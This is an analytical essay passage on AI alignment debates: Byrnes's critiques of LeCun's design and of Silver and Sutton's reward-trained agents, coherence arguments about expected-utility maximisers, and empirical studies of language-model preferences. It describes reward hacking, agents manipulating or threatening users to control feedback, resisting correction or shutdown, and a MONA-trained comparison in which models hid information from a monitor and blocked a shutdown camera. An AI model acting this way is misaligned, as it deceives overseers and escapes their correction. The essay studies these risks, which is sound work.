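In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of the design but argues that nobody knows how to write the cost module's Intrinsic Cost so that the machine would be controllable or kind.

Some of the drives in LeCun's paper would increase the risk. If a machine dislikes a low battery and predicts that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to manipulate them or secure its own power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar incentives. Byrnes argues that removing those drives wouldn't be enough, because the machine may need curiosity to learn, and even a wish to design better solar cells gives it reasons to seek power.

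In his paper, LeCun also proposes social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and disliking human pain, but he doesn't explain how to build them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People would rate video frames for how much joy, praise or pain they show. Engineers would train a model to predict the ratings, freeze it, and place it in the Intrinsic Cost. A machine could then score very well by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it.

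In situations unlike any in training, the machine would have to rely on the frozen model to rate new scenes correctly and on the critic to predict the ratings of new plans. Ordinary errors in these learned estimates might be harmless if they were rare, but the machine searches for plans with unusually good scores. A plan can get such a score by being excellent or by exploiting an error, so the search tends to find errors. These errors are like the back stairs in the earlier example, except that the designers may not know they exist.

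The method Byrnes describes is a guess. A commenter objected that the cost module would receive the world model's internal representations rather than raw video. Byrnes granted that this might ease the first problem but not the second, and that it might make the rating harder because people would have to interpret those representations. LeCun's 2024 lecture lists learning cost modules, and preventing bad plans where the world model is uncertain, among the "problems to solve". He and Byrnes seem to agree that this work is unfinished, but to disagree about how hard it is and whether it can wait.

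In TIME's 2023 interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun said that designing guardrails is easier than people claim, because it resembles designing laws for people. He also compared AI to jet airliners, which became safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added that thousands of passengers died along the way. Byrnes thinks the problem might take a long time to solve even with trial and error, so researchers should solve it before they finish the rest of the machine. He doesn't think it is hopeless, since human brains sometimes produce kind people.

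A concrete design made the crux easier to find. In 2019 people could dispute whether future machines would have objectives at all, and what "fixed" meant. Now that LeCun has proposed a design, the question is whether anyone can write a cost function whose safeguards still work when a capable planner searches for ways around them. Researchers could test a small version by giving a planner guardrails and a way to avoid shutdown that the guardrails' designers hadn't thought of. If the planner left the off switch alone across many such tests, Byrnes ought to worry less, and if it kept finding ways to avoid shutdown, LeCun ought to worry more. Even so, neither might change his mind much, because they could still disagree about whether results from a small planner apply to one that is smarter than its makers.

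### LeCun's position in 2026

In *World Models*, an April lecture, LeCun (2026) again proposes a machine that searches, subject to guardrails, for actions that accomplish a task. He now chairs AMI Labs, a company trying to build such systems. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says he has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain, and that people will still be their boss, so his case doesn't depend on machines staying weak.

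Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked LeCun about a series of incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. He called the incidents totally preventable.

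LeCun may well be right about that, but his argument in 2019 depended on a stronger claim, that people would be competent enough to include the brakes. By his own account, a leading AI company built bad brakes. Agents that do harm while carrying out their instructions are also close to what Russell warned about, although this incident doesn't show that they would resist shutdown.

LeCun can answer that these agents are language models and lack his guardrails. Brown University (2026) quotes him as saying that it "might be dangerous" to produce actions without being able to predict their consequences, as he thinks such agents do. This is a better defense of his own design than of his optimism about AI in general, which also depends on what other companies build. But he gave another reason for optimism in Seoul that October, saying that AI improves gradually, so a machine able to dominate humanity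 couldn't appear suddenly (Park Ji-eun, 2026, in the Korean news site iNews24). If so, engineers would have time to learn from their mistakes.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) writes that he used to tell himself the catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find fixes in time. He attributes this to motivated reasoning, and says he could no longer keep it up once ChatGPT came out.

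## Whether advanced AI must maximise expected utility

Russell's robot pursued an objective because its designers had given it one. An older and more ambitious argument concludes that any sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it had an objective, whatever its designers intended:

- General claim: expected utility maximisers seek power and resist correction.
- Classification: advanced AI will be an expected utility maximiser, because others could exploit it if it were anything else.
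- Conclusion: advanced AI will seek power and resist correction.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the chance of each outcome. Suppose an agent assigns 100 to a cure for some disease, 60 to a partial treatment and 0 to no progress. A project with a 50% chance of a cure and a 50% chance of no progress has an expected utility of 50, so the agent prefers a guaranteed partial treatment. If the agent assigned 40 to the partial treatment instead, it would prefer the project.

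In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this pattern exactly when they meet four conditions, known as the VNM axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B is better than C and worse than A, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
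- Independence: adding the same chance of some third thing to both options doesn't change which one it prefers.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent breaks the second condition by preferring an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple. It starts with an apple and $10, and will pay a cent each time to swap its fruit for one it prefers.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Money left |
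|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and 1 cent | Cherry | $9.99 |
| 2 | Cherry and 1 cent | Banana | $9.98 |
| 3 | Banana and 1 cent | Apple | $9.97 |

The agent has its apple back and is three cents poorer. After 333 rounds it has an apple and one cent. No utility function fits its preferences, because it would have to give the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple. An agent that assigns 3 to the apple, 2 to the banana and 1 to the cherry refuses the first trade.

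Inconsistent beliefs can cost money in the same way, through a set of bets called a Dutch book. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives a particularly bad example from a language model's forecasts of a share price. The model gave one range of returns a 40% chance, the next range 38.33%, and the two ranges together 81.67%. At those odds, someone could buy a bet that pays $1 on each range for a total of 78.33 cents, and sell a bet that pays $1 on the two ranges together for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, leaving a sure profit of 3.34 cents.

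Yudkowsky defends the classification by arguing that such inconsistencies make an agent do worse by its own standards, and that strong enough optimisation will remove any that are simple enough for people to predict. He concludes that people should expect a very advanced AI to look like an expected utility maximiser.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replies that everything looks like an expected utility maximiser if the utility function can be about anything. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility if the complete history of what it does has a utility of 1 and every other possible history has a utility of 0, because no other behaviour could score higher. The same construction works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and for one that follows a long, randomly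 generated list of actions.

It matters that the utility function scores whole histories. Shah's formula awards a point for each step at which the robot does what it would in fact do, which works if nothing can end the run early. But suppose the run could last 100 steps, and someone will switch the robot off after ten unless it uses one step to block the switch. Twitching throughout earns 10 points, while blocking the switch and twitching for the other 99 steps earns 99, so a robot that only twitches isn't maximising that score. It does maximise a utility function that assigns 1 to its actual history and 0 to all others.

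The fruit trader can also maximise expected utility. Having an apple after three trades is part of a different history from having one before them, and the trader may like histories with a lot of trading. In that case nobody has cheated it, since it paid three cents for something it wanted.

"Expected utility maximiser" therefore needs the numbered senses that Chalmers recommends:

| Sense | General claim | Classification |
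|---|---|---|
| Maximiser₁: its behaviour maximises some utility function over whole histories | False, since the twitching robot seeks no power and resists nothing | True of everything |
| Maximiser₂: it has stable preferences about how the world turns out, and acts on them | Much more plausible | Needs an argument of its own |

This is an extreme case of the trade-off between broad and narrow kinds. If every system is a K system, *c* is 1 and the formula for the chance of failure reduces to *g*, so the classification adds nothing to a forecast about advanced AI in general. The narrow sense also has exceptions, such as a machine whose most preferred outcome is being switched off, but most agents with preferences about how the world turns out would have some use for resources.

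Shah agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot, and he expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually pursue goals, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. But he argues that these are facts about what people build and don't follow from any theorem about consistency. He doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be harmless, and someone could accept his objection completely and still give the conclusion a high probability.

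### Where preferences about outcomes would come from

Yudkowsky can say that he never meant maximiser₁. He grants that an agent can't work out from pure logic what to want, or even that all apples are equally good. His argument starts with an agent that already wants things like fruit and money, and shows how it has to trade to avoid wasting them. The argument therefore doesn't cover the twitching robot.

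That seems a fair reading, but the classification still needs the premise that advanced AI will care about outcomes. Training could support that premise. If developers reward a system for its results, training will weed out strategies that run in circles, such as pointless trading, much as natural selection weeds out animals that walk endlessly between three waterholes without drinking. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how developers train the system.

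Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker classification. She takes goal-directed behaviour to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that the demand for coherence pushes a system towards such behaviour, even if it doesn't guarantee it. This is easier to defend than the claim that advanced AI must maximise expected utility, but it supports only a conclusion about what advanced AI tends to do.

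The pressure to become more coherent also doesn't determine what a system will end up wanting. The fruit trader liked all its trades, so it isn't obvious that it would see the missing three cents as the thing to fix. If it does decide to reform, it can reverse any one of its three preferences, and which one it reverses determines whether its favourite becomes the apple, the banana or the cherry.

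### Thornley on the missing theorems

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley disputes an earlier step. He writes that for about fifteen years people in AI safety had cited "coherence theorems" as showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available to it. He says no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, for instance, assumes the four conditions. It doesn't show that an agent that breaks one of them will lose anything, so each condition needs its own defence.

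The money pump is a decent defence of transitivity, but completeness is harder to defend. Suppose an agent has no preference between a concert ticket and a restaurant voucher. If it were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the ticket would make it prefer the ticket. But it may find the two so hard to compare that it also has no preference between the voucher and the ticket plus a dollar. Its preferences are then incomplete, and no utility function fits them, because the voucher would need the same number as both the ticket and the ticket plus a dollar.

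A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the agent the voucher for its ticket and dollar, and then the ticket alone for the voucher. The agent has no objection to either swap, and would end up a dollar poorer. But it can protect itself by refusing anything worse than something it has already given up. Under this rule it refuses the last swap and keeps the voucher, while still having no preference between the voucher and the ticket. A defender of completeness can answer that the agent acts from then on as if it ranked the voucher above the ticket, so an observer might never notice the gap.

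Gaps in a system's preferences affect the conclusion about correction, because a system with no preference between staying on and being off would have no reason to give up anything to avoid being switched off.

Part of the disagreement in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems* is about what "coherence theorem" means. One reader called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and wanted a more compelling case against completeness. Others thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem was obviously a coherence theorem. Thornley reserves the term for a result that ends with the agent choosing a worse strategy, while his critics use it for any result that leads from sensible-looking conditions to a utility function. If both sides gave up the term, they could still disagree about the question Thornley poses, which is whether sufficiently advanced agents will satisfy the four conditions.

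Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also reconstructs the argument from exploitation and finds that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. One gap in the argument is that an agent can avoid exploitation without being unexploitable. Perhaps nobody ever offers it the right trades, or it notices that the third trade would bring it back to its apple and refuses. Shah adds that an agent may leave an inconsistency alone because fixing it isn't worth the trouble. If the fruit trader has one chance in a thousand of meeting someone who will run the pump for ten rounds, its expected loss is 0.03 cents. An inconsistency that loses it money every day would be more worth fixing, so the pressure to be consistent should be strongest in the decisions an agent makes most often, or with the most at stake.

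### How consistent language models are

Researchers can test models for consistency instead of arguing about what theorems imply. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, presenting each pair in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so if 500 utilities fit a model's choices, those choices have a lot of structure.

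The fit improved as models got larger. Random choices would make a quarter of all sets of three outcomes form a cycle like the fruit trader's, but in the largest models fewer than 1% did. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible outcomes, which maximising expected utility requires in addition to a ranking. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

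Later studies find less coherent preferences. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each chose between moral principles in 12 sets of short scenarios. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets of choices, but the model applied its ranking decisively in only eight. GPT-5.2 did best, with a single ranking fitting 10 of its 12 sets. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and found that models which reason before answering satisfy them more often than models which don't. This finding and the effect of model size give some support to Yudkowsky's expectation that more capable systems will be more coherent.

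Maximising expected utility takes more than a consistent ranking, though, because weighing a gamble requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. Models do worse at this. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), twelve models chose between investments and ranked them consistently, with perfect or nearly perfect scores for transitivity. But moving an option to a different place on the list, or adding a third option that was worse in every respect, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

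In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with dollar amounts. If a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $300 for one flight and $240 for another, it should also estimate that the traveller would be indifferent between them when the first costs $60 more. Six models gave answers to such questions, about flights, flats and hotels, that no single utility function could reproduce. These were judgments about a user whose tastes the researchers had described, so they show less about any preferences of the models' own.

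Some cycles in a model's preferences may come from a mixture of consistent rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes. Suppose a model answers a third of the time from the ranking apple, banana, cherry, a third from banana, cherry, apple, and a third from cherry, apple, banana. Two times in three, it will choose the apple over the banana, the banana over the cherry, and the cherry over the apple. Its average preferences therefore form a cycle that a money pump could exploit, even though each ranking is consistent. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, suggests testing a model's consistency within one role at a time, since it's unclear why its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers in another role. It is then also unclear whether the classification should treat the model as the maximiser, or whichever role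 it is playing.

Models' beliefs vary even more in coherence than their preferences do. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts of 15 models. It ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the least coherent. Irrelevant details in the question could raise the profit tenfold.

### Whether the preferences do anything

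All these tests measure whether a language model has stable preferences about outcomes, so they bear on whether it is a maximiser₂. No experiment is needed to show that it is a maximiser₁. But a maximiser₂ must also act on its preferences, and most of the tests only record the model's answers to questions.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) checked whether seven models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted a utility ranking to each model's choices, and it predicted 94% of the choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

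The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the preferences made no detectable difference. The models could have done better work, because what they produced when urged to try hard won 77% of the time. They also responded to some consequences. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no cause.

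The models didn't produce better work for a good outcome than for no outcome. They should have if they were making their best effort even for their least favourite group, perhaps because many of the outcomes were lives saved. A better reason for caution is that effort on a writing task is only one way to act on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what advice they gave about donations and which requests they refused.

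There is fair evidence that large models rank outcomes consistently when asked, but much weaker evidence that these rankings guide what they do. The argument depends on the second claim, because a system that only reports preferences has no reason to seek power. None of these experiments followed an agent through a long task, where the effect of its rankings on its actions would matter most.

Mazeika and colleagues also collected some evidence on the general claim. They labelled outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. As models got larger and their choices more coherent, most ranked outcomes involving coercive power lower. Their preference for other kinds of power was moderate and didn't change with size. This fits Andrews's warning that coherence doesn't determine which objective a system has. The rankings provide little evidence about whether the models would seek power as a means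 to something else, which is what the general claim is about.

The results on correction were more worrying. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and asked the models to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed, as we would expect from the reasoning about the off switch. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Zhou and Ackerman's result supports this caution, since the models they tested ranked some outcomes near the bottom and then worked just as hard to bring them about.

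## Byrnes against Silver and Sutton on agents trained by reward

It is hard to tell whether language models act on the preferences they report. The question hardly arises for an AI that its designers build to pursue goals for years at a time. In the spring of 2025 David Silver, the researcher behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped to found modern reinforcement learning, proposed an AI of this kind. Steven Byrnes replied, as he had to LeCun, that the designers had no workable way to make it care about people. His argument has two premises:

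- General claim: highly capable agents trained mainly by reward will turn on people when it pays to, unless someone invents a reward function that prevents it.
- Classification: Silver and Sutton's approach builds highly capable agents trained mainly by reward.
- Conclusion: those agents will turn on people when it pays to, unless someone invents such a reward function.

Both sides accept the classification. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of agents trained by reward. Silver (2025), in *The Era of Experience*, the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, calls the transition to such agents inevitable. He has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round (*Era of Experience*, a 2026 blog post). Sutton has cofounded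 Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital.

A premise swap on the classification would therefore change almost nothing. The disagreement is within the general claim, which has several steps.

### Rewards from the world

Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object that someone who rates a cake recipe by reading it judges it before anyone has tasted the cake. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want the reward to depend on results, such as exam marks, carbon dioxide levels or what the eater thinks of the cake. They cite AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated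 a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

No single measurement makes a good goal for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest that the reward function could itself be a neural network. Its input would be the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and its output would be a score. If the user asks for help getting fitter, the score might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The combination is then adjusted according to how satisfied the user is.

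A simplified example without heart rate shows how this is meant to work even if nobody knows the right weights in advance. The score is the user's daily steps, in thousands, plus hours of sleep. A gentle routine that leads to 9,000 steps and 7.5 hours of sleep scores 16.5. A punishing one that leads to 16,000 steps and 5.5 hours scores 21.5, so the assistant recommends it. The user complains of exhaustion, and the reward function learns to count sleep four times as heavily. Now the gentle routine scores 39 and the punishing one 38, so the assistant changes its advice.

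### Why Byrnes expects it to fail

Byrnes starts with specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward for behaviour its designers didn't want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles instead of following the course. The fitness assistant could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or threaten to kill them if they don't exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward gives the assistant a reason to control that feedback, for example by threatening the user.

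The other fault is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent learns to pursue something different from what the reward function rewards. An agent can't collect the reward for a plan before carrying it out, so it judges plans with a value function, a learned estimate of reward much like the critic in LeCun's design. After training, the estimate is close to the true reward in familiar situations but may be badly wrong in new ones.

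Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse to try an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the brain's reward system would score it highly. Some people with addictions even take medicine that blunts the reward. That is good for them, but a programmer would worry about an agent that edited its own reward function.

An agent that keeps learning will usually correct such mistakes, because a disappointing result changes its value function. The correction comes too late if the agent has already copied itself to another computer or rewritten the reward.

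Developers handle both faults by training an agent, watching what it does, and changing the reward or the training environment when they don't like what they see. Byrnes expects this to work for a good while and make a lot of money, but to stop working once the agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch, an agent that expects developers to change it if they see it misbehave can behave well until they can no longer change it. Warning signs might appear earlier, but Byrnes thinks developers would train away the visible ones and carry on.

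Byrnes thinks the hope that the agent would pick up decency by watching people comes from our own social instincts. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns how to get ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to follow the custom of queueing, because they have innate drives to fit in. An agent without those drives would learn only how the queue works, and would have no reason to join it if pushing in worked better.

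### Choosing among bad reward functions

Silver and Sutton can reply that user feedback will steer the system away from a bad reward function. Byrnes answers that feedback can't help if every available reward function is dangerous, and he calls the range of options a "snake pit". Adding two of his tricks to the fitness example shows the problem.

| Plan | Recorded steps (thousands) | Recorded sleep (hours) | Score, equal weights | Score, sleep × 4 | Score, sleep × 4 and steps × 0.01 |
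|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle routine | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 | 39 | 30.1 |
| Punishing routine | 16 | 5.5 | 21.5 | 38 | 22.2 |
| Tracker on a paint shaker | 100 | 7 | 107 | 128 | 29 |
| Sedating the user | 1 | 14 | 15 | 57 | 56 |

The user's complaint settled the choice between the two routines but didn't rule out the paint shaker. Giving steps almost no weight stops the shaker from scoring highest, but then sedation does. No pair of positive weights puts the gentle routine first. For it to outscore the shaker, an hour of sleep has to count for more than 182 times as much as a thousand steps, but for it to outscore sedation, an hour of sleep has to count for less than about 1.23 times as much.

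A neural network can do more than weigh two numbers, though. It could learn to distrust a tracker that records steps while the user's phone lies still, or to give no credit for sleep beyond nine hours. Byrnes pictures about a hundred adjustable weights and says he may have misunderstood the scheme. But he thinks a cleverer learning system inside the reward function would only change how the agent games it. That is plausible for an agent that searches hard for gaps, but a toy example with two weights can't establish a prediction about every scheme anyone has yet described.

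As with LeCun's design, Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. He expects that a suitable reward function exists, though he has since granted that even a good design might have settings that people could find only by trial and error. He wants theorists to first find a range of reward functions that includes some safe ones.

### The best case for Silver and Sutton

Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They hope that people can correct a bad reward function a little at a time. If an agent were making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources.

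On a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver described a system whose overall goal is to support human well-being, and that changes course as soon as its paperclips begin to cause distress. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take "an enormous amount of research". Byrnes objects that Silver hasn't explained how to write a reward function that produces such a goal. An agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could suppress the signs without relieving the distress.

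A commenter on Byrnes's post offered a stronger defence of Silver. Silver could concede that the sketch is insufficient and still expect researchers to fix it over many attempts before any agent can do irreparable harm. Alignment would then be an ordinary engineering problem. Silver and Sutton also point out that agents learning from the physical world have to wait for results, as in a drug trial, which is a reason to expect enough time for those attempts. That seems right for medicine, but AlphaProof needed no laboratory for its hundred million proofs, and an agent could practise breaking into computers at a similar pace.

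An agent's ability to adapt also does not always help the people correcting it. An agent that learns what upsets people can stop doing it or hide it. A user who complains about the wrong thing will make the reward function worse.

Sutton replied to Byrnes on X by 25 April 2025, the day after the post appeared, and Byrnes answered in a thread there. In a talk that Byrnes criticises in the post, Sutton had objected to worrying about AIs when "they don't even exist yet". Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton's paper is also about AIs that don't exist yet. Sutton went further in Shanghai that September. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) quotes him as saying that people and organisations who benefit from the fear are stoking it. Even if they are, whether anyone can write a safe reward function is a separate question.

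Sutton may also have a different idea of failure. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued in 2023 that it may be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy one day. Silver, by contrast, has said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So although they wrote the same proposal, they may not share a crux. A proof that no reward function keeps agents under control might change Silver's mind about the project and leave Sutton's largely unchanged.

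### Cruxes in the comments

The longest exchange under Byrnes's post is about whether developers must solve specification gaming before these agents can become very capable. A commenter thought they probably must, because AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go, became superhuman in games where cheating is nearly impossible. Agents rewarded for research might learn to write papers that look good but don't work, and progress would stall until someone fixed the problem. The fix might also help with alignment.

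Byrnes answered with the example of an agent trained with a reward button. Its operators tell it to earn a billion dollars, and they press the button only after the money has arrived and everyone has checked how the agent got it. They can judge the result without knowing how to achieve it, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. Rewards would be rare, but Byrnes expects that any AI able to run a company could learn from rare rewards. Such an agent would be very profitable until it became able to seize the button.

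Byrnes doesn't think the button would work for alignment research. The agent would learn to produce arguments that convince people, and alignment researchers' long-running disagreements show that wrong arguments can do that. The commenter disagreed, saying that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in many fields, and called this their biggest crux. Byrnes seems to be right about tasks with visible results, which is enough to show that developers could make agents very capable while leaving the dangerous part of the problem unsolved. The button example doesn't establish how quickly they could do so, since training is slow when it has to wait for a year's accounts.

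Another commenter asked when an agent's values form. AI researchers might reasonably think that a young agent, too weak to force anyone to praise it, will get bad feedback whenever it tries. It would learn to dislike coercion and would still dislike it as it grew stronger. The commenter wasn't reassured, and expected the agent to learn some complicated stand-in for reward that goes wrong in unfamiliar situations.

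Byrnes compared the idea to saying that AlphaZero will learn early on that losing its queen is bad and so will never discover a queen sacrifice. A good learner revises its early lessons when something else earns more reward. He also noted that people 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, and that their descendants invented them because they trigger the brain's innate rewards.

The chess comparison is less decisive than it looks, because AlphaZero could safely try a sacrifice in millions of games, while an agent caught threatening its user may not get another try. Byrnes's own example of the refused drug also shows that learned values can stop someone from trying something very rewarding. An agent might refuse to seize its reward button for the same reason, but only if it had learned to dislike doing so. Byrnes thinks an agent rewarded whenever someone presses a button will probably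 come to want the button pressed. It might then refuse to tamper with the wire behind the wall and still seize the button.

Byrnes replied to the defence of Silver that a further crux is whether the problem has a solution people can realistically put into practice. If it doesn't, many rounds of improvement won't help, however early they start.

### What DeepMind found about long-term planning

Some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind tested one part of the general claim. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied reward hacks that take several steps, where an early step earns nothing by itself but makes a later one pay. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it scores an action by the reward now plus the rewards that follow:

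*r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

Here *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. Their method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), sets *γ* to 0 and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action looks for the future. The agent can still follow long plans, but it gains nothing from steps whose point the overseer doesn't see.

In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. It earned high measured reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

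In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions. The monitor may not be why the ordinary model hid nationality, though, because the model still hid it when the researchers accidentally rewarded open mentions.

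The third experiment comes closest to Byrnes's worry about correction. An agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. An agent that leaves the camera alone earns 0.90 if pushing in one box takes 10 steps, while an agent that blocks the camera and pushes in both boxes earns 1.70 if that takes 30 steps. The ordinary agent blocked the camera when it planned far enough ahead, but the MONA agent didn't. Like Russell's coffee robot, this shows that an incentive exists in a simple world, but it is little evidence of how often a trained agent would find such a trick in a complicated one.

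Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the overseer's approval on what actually happened next, with a frozen copy of the model making the loan decision, and the hidden signals came back. Silver and Sutton want to reward agents for results because judging actions in advance limits what an agent can discover, but in this experiment judging in advance protected the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would struggle to produce AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Silver and Sutton would expect this drawback. MONA also doesn't stop single-step hacks, such as code that contains the expected answers, and Farquhar's team doesn't recommend it for today's systems. Byrnes thinks MONA is too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI will probably need long-term goals. But he thinks the unexpected plans that come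 from such goals are the danger, while Silver and Sutton consider them the benefit.

### A test of the general claim

None of these experiments included a reward function that improves as users complain, which is the part of the proposal that Silver and Sutton rely on for safety. To test it, researchers could train assistants to serve simulated users, let complaints adjust the reward, and leave several ways to fake the measurements or silence the complaints. They would then repeat the training with agents that plan further and further ahead, and have separate checkers measure how the users were really doing.

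If Silver and Sutton are right, complaints should keep reducing the harm as planning improves. If Byrnes is right, complaints should reduce the harm from weaker planners, but stronger ones will learn to prevent complaints or mislead the people who make them. The agents would have to learn from experience, because both sides already know that a planner with a full map of the environment will find an exploit by calculation alone.

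The same set-up could test whether early values last. Researchers would first train an agent that cannot control its feedback, then give it a way to do so and see whether it uses it. In the comments, Byrnes agreed that an AI that could seize its reward button and chose not to would be "obviously reason for optimism". But an agent waiting for a safer moment would also leave the button alone, so some trials would have to convince it that nobody could see or stop it.

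## Whether language models belong to the same kind as reward-trained agents

Someone could accept Byrnes's whole case against Silver and Sutton and still not worry much, because today's leading AI systems are language models, which are first trained to imitate human writing. Byrnes (2026) answers this objection in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than people. By "ruthless sociopath" he means a system that will lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefits from doing so, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

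### Imitation or consequentialism

The argument has four premises:

- Two sources: an AI that can do something as hard as running a company for years must have a way of finding actions that work, and only two ways succeed in practice. It can imitate skilled people, or it can search for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
- Today's models: language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation.
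- Their successors: superintelligence requires the full power of consequentialism.
- General claim: consequentialism makes an AI ruthless, unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Byrnes therefore expects superintelligence to be ruthless by default. He thinks it doesn't matter much whether it grows out of language models. Either they will keep relying on imitation and never become superintelligent, and some other kind of AI will, or someone will modify them to use consequentialism fully. He expects them to keep relying on imitation.

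Byrnes needs the claim about today's models to explain why their mostly decent behaviour isn't reassuring, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose someone gives the general claim a 50% chance of being true, and assumes that a ruthless model would have been detected by now. If they think there is only a 10% chance that today's models rely on consequentialism, the models' decent behaviour should lower their confidence in the general claim to about 47%. If they think the chance is 80%, their confidence should fall to about 17%. (A ruthless model might also behave well to avoid detection, which would make decent behaviour weaker evidence in both cases.) So evidence about how today's models work can change what people should expect of later ones.

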